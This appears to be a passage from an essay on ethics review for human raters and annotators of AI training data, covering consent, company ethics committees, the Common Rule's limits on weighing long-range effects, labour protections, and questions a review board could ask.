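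For *WarBias* (2026), Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk asked Ukrainian volunteers and students to review stereotypes about veterans and displaced people. Their university has no ethics board for studies of this kind, so they set their own safeguards. They warned sensitive people not to join, let annotators stop at any time, and stored responses under pseudonymous tokens so that annotators could ask to have their contributions removed.

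The tokens allowed removal only from the stored responses. The researchers had already revised 284 of the 1,007 sets of sentences after annotators' comments, and they had used the published dataset to train versions of six models. A board could have asked the researchers to explain this to annotators beforehand.

### Review inside a company

A company outside the Common Rule can set up its own review. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) had a Human Behavioral Research Ethics Committee with an external chair, according to a case study by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society. The committee reviewed projects that studied people's behaviour and followed the protocols of institutional review boards.

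Raters did not fit this system. Its protocols required that participants be free to leave and that their pay not depend on completing a task successfully, but DeepMind paid its data workers for the tasks they performed. DeepMind therefore created separate guidelines and a separate review process for projects that used such workers.

The reasoning is understandable but somewhat backwards. A board should make sure people are free to leave, so the lack of that freedom is a poor reason to send them elsewhere. Still, a dedicated process is better than none, and a committee used to psychology experiments may know little about fair pay for piecework.

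Some of DeepMind's researchers worried about the cost and delay. Early reactions from teams that used the process were generally positive, and managers expected clear guidance to save time and produce better data. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that it was hard to assess the effect on the workers. It also notes that DeepMind already had a strong research culture and a board-style process to copy, which a more commercial company might lack.

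The guidelines encouraged researchers to communicate regularly with workers and rehire them for similar projects, but privacy restrictions and limited messaging on some platforms made this difficult. A company that cannot reach past raters also cannot ask them to consent to a new use of their data.

Company committees are also hard for outsiders to judge. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) drew on workshops with 42 members of research institutions and eight expert interviews. It found that many company committees do not publish their processes or decisions. Companies also use strict non-disclosure agreements with the external experts who advise them. A rater therefore has no way to tell whether a committee is demanding or approves everything.

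### Effects that a board may not count

Under the Common Rule, a board weighs the risks to subjects against the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)). It should not count among those risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

There are good reasons for this limit. Board members are often unpaid volunteers with little time, and few can predict what a society will do with a discovery. Without it, members could block a study of drug laws because they disliked a reform that the results might support.

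For AI, though, the limit excludes much of what matters. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that ethics committees concentrate on research methods, such as privacy and informed consent, and usually review a project only once, before it begins. It cites controversial research that passed institutional review, including image recognition applications that purportedly identified homosexuality. It says that company laboratories also approved unethical work, such as a Google paper that contributed to the surveillance of China's Uighur population. A board could protect the people who label faces from overwork and leaks without considering whom the finished system will be used to find.

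One could argue that the limit does not apply to a trained model, because a model is a working product rather than knowledge that someone has yet to apply. This argument has some force when a laboratory plans to sell the model within months. But a board would have to be unusually bold to rely on it, and would still have no authority over the later sale.

Consent offers boards a more promising way to address long-range effects. The Common Rule's instruction about those effects concerns how a board weighs risks, but the rule separately requires investigators to give people the information that a reasonable person would want when deciding whether to take part. Many reasonable people would want to know that their work may help build a military system. So although a board could not reject a project because a ministry might misuse the model, it could require the investigators to tell raters that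 a ministry is a likely customer, so that the raters can decide for themselves whether to take part.

This works only for non-exempt human subjects research, and only for uses that investigators can foresee. If a laboratory has no military customers and no plans to seek any, the board can at most require it to say whether it rules them out.

### The case for treating feedback as labour

Kaushik and colleagues want employment and workplace safety rules to protect raters who fall outside the definition of a human subject. The Weizenbaum Institute's *New Publication* announces principles for academics who hire data workers. These principles address what the institute sees as gaps in existing ethics guidelines.

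Applying labour rules to data work is attractive in cases like *DyadMem*, whose nine annotators worked eight hours a day, five days a week, for two months, which most people would call a job. Labour rules deal directly with low pay, unpaid waiting and exhausting material, whereas an ethics board might regard high pay mainly as a possible pressure to take part. Labour rules can also apply to private companies that never deal with a board.

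Treating people who rate AI outputs as workers leaves gaps. Many raters are independent contractors, who lack much of the protection that employees have, and chatbot users who click a thumbs-down are not workers. Most workers, such as carpenters, also have no say in how others use what they make.

But labour protections can cover a worker's conscience. British law lets doctors and nurses refuse to take part in most abortions but doesn't let them stop the procedure. A similar rule for raters would suit the pacifist. Workers can also win more by acting together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting system, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees could protest because they had found out what Google was building, but platform secrecy rules often prevent raters from finding out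 what they are helping to build.

A rater can be treated as both a worker and a research subject. A nurse who joins a trial of new shift patterns at her hospital is both, and each status gives her different protections. A rater should likewise get fair pay and safe conditions for the work, and a separate choice about uses of the data beyond those the laboratory described.

### Questions about an open-ended dataset

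The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends reviewing high-risk projects at several stages, such as when researchers collect the data and again before they publish. A feedback dataset with no fixed purpose would benefit from a further review before each new kind of use. At each stage, a board, or a company committee acting as one, could ask:

- What do the raters think their work is for? Has anyone asked a few of them after they read the documents?
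- Are the raters applying your standards, reporting their own preferences or representing a community?
- What could someone learn about one rater by putting together all the answers under that rater's code?
- Which later uses do you already expect, and which of them would a reasonable rater want to know about?
- Which uses have you ruled out, and who can stop you if you change your mind?
- Who else will receive the data or a model trained on it, and will the same limits bind them?
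- What new analysis, customer or test result would bring this project back to us?
- Can you still reach the raters in two years, and what will you do with the data of those you cannot reach?
- If a rater withdraws, what will remain in published files and trained models?
- Will a rater who refuses a later use still get work?

The hypothetical laboratory could answer most of these questions within a week. It would have the most trouble saying who can stop it, since its contracts give it full ownership of the comparisons and no outside body has a say. If the answer was not convincing, a board could still approve collection for the chat assistant alone. The laboratory would then have to apply again before using the comparisons for anything else, and explain what it had told the raters in the meantime.
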